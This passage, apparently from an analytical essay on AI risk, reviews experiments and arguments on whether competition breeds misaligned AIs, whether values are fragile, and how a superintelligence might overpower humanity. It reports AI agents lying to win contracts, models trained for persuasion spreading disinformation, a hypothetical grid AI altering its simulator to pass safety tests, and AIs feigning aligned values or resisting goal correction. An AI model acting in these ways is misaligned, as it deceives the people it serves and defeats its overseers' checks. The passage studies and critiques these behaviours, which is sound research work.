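The outcome also depends on the size of the fine for a wrong answer. The average agent at the end of the accuracy market wrote 283 more tokens than its counterpart in the token market and was right 84 percentage points more often. If a market charged one unit per token and also fined wrong answers, the more accurate agent would lose less money than the terse one once the fine exceeded $283/0.84 \approx 337$ units, well below the 500 charged in the accuracy market. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing such a mixed market but haven't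 done so.

### Training for an audience's approval

Competition can also change an AI through training. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learnt to predict what the audience thought of both versions.

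The training made the models somewhat more persuasive. After text feedback, Llama's sales pitches beat those of the untrained model in about 56% of simulated comparisons, and real people also chose them 56% of the time (520 of 925 cases). GPT-4o checked all the texts for misconduct such as false product claims and disinformation. Misconduct became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and misconduct type, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful.

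The percentage increases sound more dramatic than the changes in the underlying rates. Ordinary training raised Qwen's rate of misrepresenting products by 57%, but only from 0.91% to 1.43% of pitches, or from about 9 to 15 in 1,024. Qwen's pitches hardly won more often after this training. Training with text feedback nearly tripled disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.66% to 4.79%, but reduced it in Llama's from 7.78% to 5.53%. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different ways of training Llama. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%.

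El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies. Misrepresentation in sales and populism in campaign statements still rose by 18–19% on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

One trained model invented a silicone case for a watch, which is misalignment with the customer and could break consumer protection law. Some of the other misconduct is less clear. One post counted as disinformation because it gave a death toll of 80 when the news story said at least 78, which could be carelessness. In either case, one model was adapting to its audience, and no model became more common at another's expense. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports a similar side effect when researchers reward models only for persuasion,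 and finds that safeguards can reduce it.

### Bidding for contracts

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents adapted by rewriting their own instructions. Pairs of agents competed for contracts in 50 scenarios. In one, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs ten days but charges $6,500, so neither can honestly promise what the client wants. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only what the bidders said, and an auditor, who compared their statements with the facts. After a session, the agent reflected on why it had won or lost and rewrote its strategy once.

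The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade lying, the share of contracts the models won rose from 2–10% before the rewrite to 20–48% after it. The share of sessions with at least one falsehood rose only from 84–94% to 90–98%. The share of turns containing a falsehood rose more, from 64% to 78% for GPT-5. The models already lied often, and the rewrite seems mainly to have made them more persuasive.

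Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", a term from biology for a strategy that rare rivals can't displace once nearly everyone uses it. A single rewrite by a single agent can't test that. The experiment also had no honest competitor, since even the agents told not to lie did so in about 40% of turns. In two of the three models tested, these agents made more false claims per session than agents without such guidance. Lying also carried no penalty, because the client never found out that a winner couldn't deliver.

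This was misalignment with the client, though a bidder's owner might have approved. The agents adapted individually, as in El and Zou's training, and much of the lying came before any adaptation. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) provides a baseline from a simulation in which models ran competing businesses and emailed one another. Nobody prompted them to misbehave, yet 12.6% of 2,583 emails were misaligned, mostly because they contained false claims that the sender could have checked. The rate declined as the runs went on, so longer competition doesn't always make agents less honest.

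### Drift and imitation

Experience can make an agent behave worse even when it has no competitors. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) let agents solve maths problems either by reasoning, which deducted 0.2 units from their score, or by writing code, which deducted 0.7. A right answer earned 1.2 units on easy problems and 5 on hard ones. Writing code therefore gives a higher expected score only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 42 percentage points on an easy problem, or 10 on a hard one.

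After up to five easy problems, agents got used to skipping code and did worse on hard problems. In a small Qwen model trained to use code, code use on 157 hard problems fell from 57% to 17%, and accuracy fell from 59% to 45%. Without this training, the same model's accuracy fell only from 55% to 50%, so the trained version ended up less accurate. This was poor work by a single agent, which had learnt a rule that suited easy problems and applied it to hard ones.

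Han and colleagues also studied how behaviour spreads when agents see one another's choices. Eight agents decided over three rounds whether to "collude". The researchers had trained some versions of the model against colluding. Collusion usually spread when it needed two or four colluders to succeed, and usually collapsed when it needed six or eight. In one group of agents trained against collusion, where success needed four colluders, five colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

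This change spread through the population by imitation, without any agent being replaced. But the label "collusion" is misleading. In Han and colleagues' example, colluding means investing in a shared pool that makes money for the group if enough agents join. It counts as misaligned only because the training discouraged it. Han and colleagues also found a more encouraging result in a game where agents bargained on behalf of opposing sides. Agents with alignment training kept to their assigned side over six rounds, while untrained agents increasingly drifted from it.

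Earlier work had found that the outcome can depend on the model. In Vallinder and Hughes (2024), *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, 12 agents played a game in which one agent could give resources to another, who received double the amount. All agents gain if everyone gives, but each does best by keeping what it has. After each game, the richest six survived, and six newcomers read their strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three of five runs and fell slightly with GPT-4o in all five. In the three Claude runs where it rose, agents gave away 50–54% of their resources in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two, which suggests that cooperation has to start above some threshold to grow.

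Vallinder and Hughes did apply selection across a population, but they concede that biased rewriting may explain part of the result. Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors they learnt from, and GPT-4o's were often less so. A neutral condition like Pilgrim and colleagues' could have separated the effect of selection from that of biased rewriting. The selfish agents were also aligned with their instructions, which were to finish with as many resources as possible. Cooperation among AIs can harm people, for example if they collude to fix prices.

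### Larger populations

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users, each with an assistant based on one of three models and prompted to be either collective or selfish. The assistants played three games in which individual gain conflicts with the common good, such as harvesting a resource that regrows slowly. Users tended to copy the set-ups of users who earned more, and set-ups occasionally changed at random. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times, for 2,000 generations each.

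When assistants played in groups of four, collective set-ups ended up with 18–56% of users, depending on the game, compared with only 9–19% in groups of 64. In the larger groups, players in all three games got less than a quarter of the way from the worst possible result to the best. Small groups probably do better through group selection, because some happen to consist entirely of cooperators.

This is selection across a population, because users abandon assistants that earn less. The winning assistants did what their own users asked, so they were misaligned only with the other users.

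*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) comes closest to addressing whether selection favours AIs that neglect humans. It simulates 100 farms, run by OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, that grow hops or barley and trade to make beer. Each farm decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. In every round, 40 farms disappear, and farms that invested more are more likely to take over the vacant places. A short written constitution guides each farm, and the model revises it after every round.

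All the farms in a run began with the same constitution. The first constitution had a rule to give humans at least half of the farm's beer, but farms gave an average of only 14% over 100 rounds. A second added a rule against trading with anyone who wouldn't commit to giving 40%, which raised the average to 22%. A third also ruled out partners who weren't selective about their own partners, which raised it to 27%, but farms then refused so many trades that humans received hardly more beer than under the second. By the last 20 rounds, the share had fallen to about 6% whichever constitution the farms had started with.

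Chassang's mathematics helps to explain the collapse. Suppose that a fraction $u$ of farms are selfish and the rest are enforcers, which give humans a fraction $s$ of their beer and refuse to trade with selfish farms. A selfish farm finds a willing partner with probability $u$ and invests everything, while an enforcer finds one with probability $1-u$ and invests only $1-s$ of its beer. Selfish farms therefore grow faster if

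$$u > (1-s)(1-u), \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad u > \frac{1-s}{2-s}.$$

If enforcers give away half of their beer, selfish farms need a third of the population to take over, whereas enforcers need two-thirds to win it back. A chance run of mutations is therefore much more likely to tip the population towards selfishness than away from it. Chassang proves that, when mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, the long-run share of enforcers among $N$ farms is at most $(1-s)^{N-1}$. With $s$ at one half and 11 farms, this bound is below 0.1%.

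A remedy based on the same reasoning is to use "pragmatic" enforcers, which give to humans and exclude others only while enforcers form a large majority. This keeps them from being wiped out when they are few. They kept humans' share higher, and for longer, than the other constitutions did.

This is selection across a population, and giving less to humans is misalignment with humans. But the experiment combines selection with rewriting. The revisions were meant to make farms more productive, and a constitution could hold only ten principles, so notes on seed yields may have crowded out the rule about sharing even without selection. Chassang reports no neutral condition that would show how much of the drop in giving came from rewriting alone.

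### What the experiments can't settle

In all these studies, the experimenters decided what counted as success. Pilgrim and colleagues got accurate agents when they fined mistakes and inaccurate ones when they didn't. This shows that selection can quickly move a population of AIs in either direction, but not which rules real markets will impose. Chassang's farms can expand only with beer that humans don't receive, but a real company usually gets the money to expand by serving its customers. El and Zou point out that real users could check claims and punish fabrications, which their simulated audience couldn't do.

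The populations were also small, with 8 agents in Han and colleagues' game, 20 in Pilgrim and colleagues' markets and 512 users at most. By a rule of thumb in population genetics, selection reliably outweighs chance only if the population size times the advantage is well above one. For 20 agents and a 5% advantage, the product is exactly one. Experiments of this size can therefore reveal strong selection, but probably not the slight advantages that Hendrycks expects to add up over many generations. In most of them, selection also acted only on written instructions, while the underlying models, already shaped by training, stayed the same.

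These experiments provide even less evidence about whether misalignment eventually stops growing. Ying and colleagues allowed only one rewrite. Pilgrim and colleagues stopped after 25 rounds, when the average agent in the token market was still losing 60 units a round, so there was still pressure to write less. Willis and colleagues ran their simulation until the mix of set-ups settled, and sharing in Chassang's game fell to a low level without disappearing. But the final level of selfish assistants depended heavily on group size, and Chassang set high rates of farm replacement and rewriting to reduce computation. Neither simulation tracked deception, and the experiments that did track it ran for too few generations to show whether it levels off.

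## Whether a small error in an AI's values becomes a large loss

Even if selection or careful engineering left every AI only slightly misaligned with humanity, a small error in a powerful AI's values could still cause people to lose nearly everything. The best-known defence of this idea, called value fragility, is Yudkowsky's blog post *Value is Fragile* (2009). He writes that any future not shaped by "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" will contain almost nothing of worth. Metamorals are roughly the standards by which people revise their morals.

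Yudkowsky argues by example. He imagines a mind that has nearly every human value but doesn't dislike repetition, a case he and Soares later revisited. Another mind wants the feelings of making a discovery, finding love and helping a friend, but doesn't care whether these things happen, so it fills the future with the feelings alone. He also imagines a mind that makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them, though he isn't sure such a mind is possible.

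The argument seems to need these premises:

1. The AI's goal omits or distorts something that people care about.
2. The AI pushes its goal as far as its resources allow, and nobody corrects it.
3. Resources are limited, so the AI gives up whatever its goal omits.
4. A future without the missing thing is nearly worthless.

Yudkowsky says that some omissions from an AI's values, more than one but not all, would empty the future of value. So even his version of the argument doesn't imply that every misalignment results in doom. The doom in question is the loss of most of the future's value, with or without extinction.

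### Leaving a good out and weighting it wrongly

The first premise says "omits or distorts", and the difference between the two matters a great deal. Suppose an AI divides one unit of resources between two goods, $x$ and $y$, and that the true value of the result to humans is

$$U = \ln x + \ln y, \qquad x + y = 1.$$

Because of the logarithms, each extra unit of a good adds less value the more of it there is. The best split is half and half. If the AI's goal leaves out $y$, the AI maximises $\ln x$ alone and gives everything to $x$. As $y$ approaches zero, $\ln y$ falls without limit, and so does the true value.

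Now suppose the AI cares about both goods but gives them weights of 0.9 and 1.1 instead of 1 and 1. It gives each good a share in proportion to its weight, so the split is 0.45 and 0.55. The true value falls from $\ln 0.25 \approx -1.386$ to $\ln 0.2475 \approx -1.396$, a loss of about 0.01. A perfectly aligned AI would do equally badly if it had half a percent fewer resources. With weights of $1-e$ and $1+e$, the loss is $-\ln(1-e^2)$, which is about $e^2$ when $e$ is small:

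| Weights on $x$ and $y$ | Split | Loss of true value | Equivalent waste of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.29 | 13% |
| 0.1 and 1.9 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 1.66 | 56% |

Small errors in the AI's goal cause only small losses because value changes slowly near its peak. The AI in this example is a perfect maximiser, so maximising a slightly wrong goal isn't enough to cause a disaster.

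A more general result doesn't depend on logarithms. Let $f$ be the true value of each outcome and $g$ the AI's valuation, and suppose the two never differ by more than $\delta$. If $a$ is the outcome the AI chooses and $b$ is the one that is truly best, then

$$f(a) \ge g(a) - \delta \ge g(b) - \delta \ge f(b) - 2\delta.$$

The middle step holds because the AI prefers $a$ to $b$. The loss can't exceed $2\delta$, however powerful the AI is. *On the fragility of values* similarly argues that an AI maximising human utility plus some unrelated goal would still run the world well if the unrelated goal could change the total by only a little. The post concludes that values are fairly robust once specified, and that defining them is the fragile part.

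The size of a loss also depends on how many things have to go right at once. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest seeing the future's value as a product of many factors, so that a future can do well on average and still miss most of the possible value. The two-good example has this form, because $\ln x + \ln y = \ln(xy)$. If there are 1,000 goods and the AI puts a weight of 0.9 on half of them and 1.1 on the rest, the product falls to about 0.7% of its maximum. But a perfectly aligned AI with half a percent fewer resources would lose just as much, so on this view practically any waste or mistake is ruinous, including human ones.

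A narrow target isn't necessarily hard to hit, though. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed at flight. How reassuring this comparison is depends on how well AI developers aim at the right values, and engineers crashed many aeroplanes before they learned to build reliable ones.

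### When optimisation must end badly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that under fairly general conditions, leaving something people care about out of an AI's goal can be ruinous. In their model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The human gives a robot a fixed goal that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to score higher on that goal.

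If the world reaches a stable state, every attribute that the goal leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could lower the attribute a little more and use the freed resources to raise something in its goal. This alone needn't be terrible. The paper's example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Overall utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best outcome sets each attribute to 5, for a total of 20. A robot that cares only about revenue and engagement pushes both to about 7.07 and the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1. The users lose 29% of the best possible utility, which is bad but survivable.

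The main theorem gives conditions for something much worse. Write $C(s) \le 0$ for the resource constraint on a state of the world $s$, and $U(s)$ for its value to the human. The conditions are:

- For every utility level $u$, the set of states with $C(s) \le 0$ and $U(s) \ge u$ is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
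- At least one attribute that the goal leaves out can fall low enough.

Then, for any level $u$, however low, the robot eventually drives utility down to $u$ or below, whichever attributes the human put in the goal and whichever algorithm the robot uses. The compactness condition is also necessary, because without it there is some incomplete goal that a robot can pursue to the limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

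Compactness holds most naturally because of diminishing returns. If each extra unit of advertising revenue matters less to people but keeps using up resources, the trade eventually stops being worthwhile, but the robot keeps making it. The condition on how far attributes can fall is less certain. Community well-being can get extremely bad, but other attributes, such as the diversity of films on a streaming service, are tolerable even at their lowest.

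Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that under their conditions "any misalignment is costly", but by misalignment they mean that the robot's goal leaves out some of the $L$ attributes. Their theorem doesn't cover a robot whose goal includes all $L$ attributes with slightly wrong weights. They also assume that the robot's goal never changes, and their remedies work by dropping that assumption.

One remedy is to prevent the robot from affecting any attribute that its goal leaves out. Any gain on its goal is then a real gain for the human. But this requires designing the robot to avoid affecting many things that nobody has specified.

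Another is for the human to update the goal at regular intervals. In the two-good example, suppose $x$ is 0.2, $y$ is 0.8 and the human can mention only one good at a time. Mentioning $x$ makes sense, because people have little of it. As the robot moves resources from $y$ to $x$, true value rises until the split is even. If the human switches the goal at that point, they keep the whole gain. If nobody intervenes, value falls, and it drops below its starting level once $x$ passes 0.8.

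Updating a robot's goal doesn't always help. A robot that destroys a great deal of $y$ for a tiny gain in $x$ does harm from the start, and the safest response is to switch it off immediately. The result therefore assumes that the robot doesn't waste resources. It also assumes that the robot changes the world slowly enough for the human to react and doesn't interfere with the human's ability to change its goal. A powerful and slightly misaligned AI might well violate that last assumption, since a new goal would get in the way of its current one.

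Combining the two remedies gives the best result. At each step, the human gives the robot a goal that includes only the attributes people currently care about most and least at the margin, and the robot leaves the rest alone. For example, three goods have logarithmic value and start with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The robot first evens out the largest and smallest shares, which gives 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35. Further steps bring all three towards one third, the best possible outcome, although the robot's goal never includes more than two goods at a time.

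### Errors that are tiny almost everywhere

An AI's values could match human ones in nearly every situation but be badly wrong in a few. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* gives the example of an AI that controls the railway switches for two trains. People value the four possible settings at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, depending on which, and 0 if both turn and crash. An AI that agrees about the first three settings but values the crash at 1 will choose the crash, even though it is right about three-quarters of the settings.

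With 20 switches there are about a million settings. To rule out such an AI, a test would have to guarantee that it agreed with people about every one of them. The AI and people would rank only about 0.0002% of pairs of settings in opposite orders. The paper proves a similar result for worlds that vary continuously. Whatever the human values are, and however strict the test, some goal passes it and leads a powerful enough optimiser to the worst possible state. The proof adds a thin spike to the human value function at its lowest point, so that the AI ranks the worst state highest.

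The spike doesn't violate the $2\delta$ bound, because the AI's error at the crash is as large as it can be, though it occurs in very few places. This seems to me the strongest mathematical argument for value fragility, but it shows only that such goals exist. The paper acknowledges that its spiked goal isn't "particularly natural" and that it doesn't show how likely training is to produce one. Estimating that likelihood would require an account of which goals training tends to produce, and the authors know of none precise enough.

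The same paper shows that including every attribute in an AI's objective isn't enough either. A restaurant's AI might have an objective that includes both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, yet weights meals so heavily that the AI buys the cheapest ingredients and sacrifices satisfaction completely. This can happen if people place a low value on some point on the frontier, which is the set of outcomes where neither attribute can improve without the other getting worse. In the two-good example, the ends of the frontier are disastrous, but an AI reaches them only if its weights are wildly wrong.

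A small error can also cause a large loss if the AI encounters it repeatedly. In an example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can pass through an intermediate state on its way to a goal worth $M$, after which it spends a very long time in an ordinary state. The designers mistakenly give the intermediate state its own reward of $M/20$, so the agent stays there forever and never reaches the goal. If reaching the goal takes 1,000 steps each time, pursuing it earns an average of $M/1000$ per step, while staying put earns $M/20$, or 50 times as much.

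An error of $M/20$ is small compared with the reward for reaching the goal but much larger than what the agent could earn per step. The $2\delta$ bound still holds, but it isn't reassuring, because it allows a loss of up to $M/10$ per step when the best possible average is $M/1000$. Whether an AI's error is small therefore depends on what the AI could realistically achieve and how long it can keep exploiting the error.

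### How much information would a safe goal need?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to show that dangerous goals are the norm. They study agents with a fixed goal that scores outcomes, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls too far below what people would get from an agent that knew nothing. A robot with a random, untrained controller falls over and does no harm, but a superintelligent robot with a random goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal. The danger comes from competence, and to avoid it a designer has to provide enough information about human preferences.

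They illustrate this with an AI that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its goal rewards few outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because the system shuts down to protect itself when a sensor reading gets too high, so the AI raises the shutdown limits. To keep passing the tests, it changes the simulator. The designers could patch both loopholes once they knew about them, but the AI could find others that nobody had thought of.

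Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that the goal has to contain about what people really want:

$$I \ge \frac{1}{p}\,D.$$

Here $p$ is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. $D$ is the gap between the performance people require and what a capable agent with an uninformed goal would achieve. If each outcome is rarely attainable, the designer effectively has to provide a long list of alternatives.

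For example, if people require a value of 0.5 on a scale that goes up to 1, and an agent with an uninformed goal would achieve about 0.01, then $D$ is about 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a billion, the minimum is 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes. Developers train language models on far more text than that, although only some of it is about what people value. Marklund and colleagues call the requirement prohibitive because they think describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes, and the designer would have to describe millions or billions of alternatives. The bound gets that large only if good outcomes are astronomically rare among the things an AI might aim for, which is plausible if most goals are like random arrangements of atoms.

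The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But someone who knows that a blackout in Ohio is bad doesn't need to be told that a blackout in Indiana is bad too. The paper relaxes the assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters. An agent that learns the value of one outcome then knows the value of every outcome in that cluster, but nothing about other clusters. The paper argues that the requirement remains enormous if similar outcomes are about equally attainable. But the agent still can't learn a general rule, and whether AIs can learn such rules about human values is much of what the two sides disagree about.

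### Learned values and learned faces

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks AIs can probably learn human values closely enough to avoid a large loss. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Grace points out that Yudkowsky's examples remove one component of human value entirely, so they give little evidence about smaller errors. By the same reasoning, human faces are fragile because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but an AI trained on photographs hardly ever does. A person writing down human values from memory might likewise forget boredom. Grace guesses that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people kept believing value was fragile after deep learning changed the method.

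Grace also doubts that a safe AI needs exactly the right values. People disagree even after long reflection, so human values span a range. A future decided by an AI within that range would be no worse for you, on average, than one decided by another human. Outside that range, a larger set of agents have bad values but still behave well because it's in their interest, as most malicious people do most of the time. Grace expects this set to shrink as agents become more capable.

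The two-good example supports Grace, because misweighting resembles the error of a system that has learned from a lot of data. But one good reply is that an AI might only pretend to have the values its developers want. Grace concedes that such an AI's values could be arbitrarily far from human ones, so the argument about small errors wouldn't apply to it. Selection for AIs that deceive their judges, as in Harris's model, would make such pretense more likely.

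The other reply is that training covers only ordinary situations, while a powerful AI would create extraordinary ones. An image generator produces typical faces, but an AI that maximised its goal would behave more like a program that searches for the image that a face detector scores highest. Such searches often end in patterns that look like noise to people. The detector works well on photographs, but nobody trained it on the strange images that a thorough search finds.

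In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander. Several train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area run from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but after that the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Moral theories likewise agree about familiar cases, such as giving to charity and not stealing from the poor. At the extremes, one theory might recommend a universe full of rats on heroin, and another an eternity of singing hymns. An AI could therefore pass every test on familiar cases without anyone knowing what its values would recommend at the extremes.

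Carlsmith also quotes Yudkowsky's explanation of why values differ from beliefs in this respect. An AI with a false belief makes wrong predictions and is corrected when they fail, but nothing similar corrects an AI whose values are right in training and wrong elsewhere. More training data would help only if it included the unfamiliar cases, which may not exist until the AI creates them.

I think this reply defends value fragility against the comparison with faces, but only in a weaker form. It gives a reason to expect large errors in unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't show that those errors would ruin everything. It also assumes that the AI stops learning before it reaches those situations. An AI that kept asking people about unfamiliar choices would get the missing examples. Marklund and colleagues suggest something like this, an agent that asks its designer about outcomes it is unsure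 of. For this to work, the AI would have to recognise that a situation was unfamiliar, and people would have to understand the situation well enough to answer.

### Does the AI have to be a maximiser?

The claim that "value is fragile" assumes that the AI pushes its goal to the limit. This premise is easy to miss because the phrase seems to be only about values. Fragility is how sensitive the future is to an error in somebody's goals, which depends on what happens after the error. An error might be fatal if people give a fixed goal to an all-powerful maximiser and then lose control of it. The same error might do little harm in a cautious AI, or in a society that could correct the AI faster than its influence grew. So two people can agree about how close an AI's values are to human ones and disagree about whether value is fragile, because they imagine different futures.

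Grace describes systems that pursue a goal without being maximisers, such as a thermostat. It would take a lot of improvement to turn one into a system that buys up mining companies to keep your room at 68 degrees. An AI could try to make Walmart profitable by forecasting demand and planning strategy, yet never consider manipulating everybody's brains, because that isn't among the patterns of behaviour it learned. Grace expects the market to favour such systems to some extent, because if maximisers tend to do harm when their goals are slightly wrong, their owners will suffer some of it. Many employers similarly prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. But the owners won't bear all of the harm, so Grace expects companies to build AIs that are more goal-directed than is good for society.

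Some designs deliberately limit optimisation. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* recommends "quantilisers", which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. Instead of choosing the action with the highest score, a quantiliser chooses at random among, say, the top 1%. Suppose one possible action in a million is catastrophic and the AI's goal mistakenly ranks it highest. A maximiser would choose it every time, while a quantiliser that picks evenly from the top 1% would choose it one time in 10,000. Over 10,000 independent choices of this kind, however, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%.

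Marklund and colleagues prove that limited optimisation can be better than none. Under mild conditions, even a goal with very little information about human preferences can improve on the uninformed agent, provided the AI doesn't stray too far from harmless default behaviour. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Developers already do something similar when they stop training early or penalise a model for departing from an earlier version of itself. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that developers usually deploy AIs after training has stopped, so the AIs aren't explicitly optimising a goal, though some people worry that the AIs behave as if they were.

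Limits cost performance, though, so the competition that Hendrycks describes could erode them too.

### An argument that condemns most humans

Carlsmith raises a different problem, which is that the argument for value fragility isn't specific to AI. The closest thing to a formal argument that he has seen is "extremal Goodhart", a version of the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Two sets of values may agree closely over the outcomes people normally consider, but extreme optimisation searches a much larger space, where they stop agreeing. The best outcome by one set of values is then no better than a random one by the other. If that is true of any small difference in values, it is also true of the differences between people's values.

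Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, or with pleasant experiences that have no connection to reality, futures that Yudkowsky calls worthless. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, behave in much the same way. But with unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer to empty it. A person's values also change over the years. Taken to its conclusion, the argument that small differences in values lead to large losses implies that you can trust nobody with the future except your present self.

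Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky accepts this conclusion, so the question is which step to reject. One reply is that people would converge on similar values if they thought for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient and so far undefended hypothesis. Another is that humans, unlike AIs, have similar bodies, genes and upbringings. This probably makes the average human a safer dictator than the average AI. But the argument from extreme optimisation sets no threshold below which differences are harmless, so this reply needs a further claim about how much similarity is enough. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do much better than a paperclip maximiser. If he is right, extreme optimisation of imperfect values isn't always disastrous, and it might not be for an AI's values either.

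He concludes that the alignment problem may be partly about the balance of power. People have never shared exactly the same values, but they live together tolerably because laws, incentives and the ability of others to resist stop anyone from rearranging the whole universe. A commenter on the essay adds that population growth fills the world with people whose values differ from yours, and few would call that a disaster.

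Carlsmith points out that a world of many AIs that maximise staples, thumbtacks and so on isn't much better than a world with one such AI. For the future to go well, some powerful agents have to care about good things at least enough to protect them. If AIs held roughly all the power and were indifferent to people, he wouldn't be surprised if people fared badly, however many AIs there were.

### Would rivals weed out extreme goals?

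Hendrycks instead uses competition to explain why a paperclip maximiser wouldn't be very fit among its rivals. Suppose two AIs can each double their wealth every year if they reinvest everything, and one spends a fifth of its annual gains on paperclips. Its wealth grows by only 80% a year, and after 20 years it has about an eighth as much as its rival. An AI that behaved like this would then be very unlikely to produce the future Yudkowsky fears, a universe full of paperclips.

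A more patient maximiser would avoid this disadvantage. If it cares about the total number of paperclips ever made, it should make none until it has beaten its rivals. In the meantime it would reinvest everything and behave exactly like an AI that cares only about growth, so selection wouldn't favour either one. Hendrycks's argument works best against AIs that are impatient or short-sighted.

Selection also doesn't replace extreme goals with human ones. *Value is Fragile* argues that human boredom, the desire for a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, is a peculiarity of our evolution. Yudkowsky is responding to the suggestion that boredom must be a universal value because it evolved and was presumably useful. He argues that most possible maximisers would explore only as much as was efficient and then repeat the best option they had found.

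Spending on humans slows growth as much as spending on paperclips, which is why Hendrycks expects "fitness convergence". This links his view to value fragility more closely than his contrast table suggests, because selection could turn a harmless error in a value's weight into a ruinous omission of that value. Suppose $x$ helps an AI lineage grow and $y$ benefits only humans. The lineage starts with equal weights on both, and selection reduces the weight on $y$ by 5% in each generation. After one generation, the loss to humans is equivalent to wasting 0.03% of the resources, which nobody would notice. After 90 generations, the AIs give $y$ only about 1% of the resources, and the loss is equivalent to wasting 80%. People could prevent this by restoring the weight on $y$ every few generations, if the AIs still let them.

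## Whether a slightly misaligned AI could and would destroy humanity

People can correct an AI's values only while it lets them, so a small error matters most in an AI that could resist correction and has a reason to. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be like that. Their thesis, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes in full, is that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence with methods and knowledge like today's. The argument needs roughly five premises:

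1. The superintelligence will have values that differ from human ones.
2. It will be able to overpower humanity.
3. It will gain by doing so, and won't care about people in a way that makes it spare them.
4. People won't get a second try if their first attempt to align it fails.
5. No other AI will stop it.

In a passage Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says the book makes little use of value fragility because today's technology is too crude to produce an AI whose values are nearly right. He expects an AI to get some values roughly right in training, then to want something very different once it has options that training never offered. Its makers would mistake a badly misaligned AI for a slightly misaligned one.

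If a reader is sure of the first premise and gives each of the others an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the conclusion has a 41% chance. At 95% each, it has an 81% chance, and the near-certainty in the book's title requires about 99% each. That requirement is less demanding than it sounds, because an AI far ahead of everyone else would make the second, fourth and fifth premises all true. Much of the dispute is about how big that lead would be.

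### Overpowering humanity

In the book's main story, humanity loses to an AI called Sable, even though its abilities level off at around the human level. Large numbers of AIs could make up for a lack of genius. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, quotes Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne, who thinks that thousands of capable agents working together will eventually find a way into a system. Security practices also developed in response to human attackers, who, unlike AI agents, have to sleep.

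Overpowering eight billion people is much harder than breaking into computers. People run the power stations and chip factories that an AI depends on, so an AI that killed them before it could run these itself would lose its electricity. Critics of the book add that if AIs gain power gradually, each may do better for a long time by compromising with people than by fighting them.

How long that period lasts depends on the pace of progress. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI has fully automated AI research, three to five years' worth of progress at the recent rate will happen in a single year. Others expect more than ten years' worth, and he gives a much larger speed-up a 10–20% chance. He suspects this difference explains much of why he is more optimistic than people who otherwise share his outlook. People would have months to notice that an AI was becoming dangerous at the pace he expects,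 but perhaps only weeks at the faster one.

### What an AI would gain from a takeover

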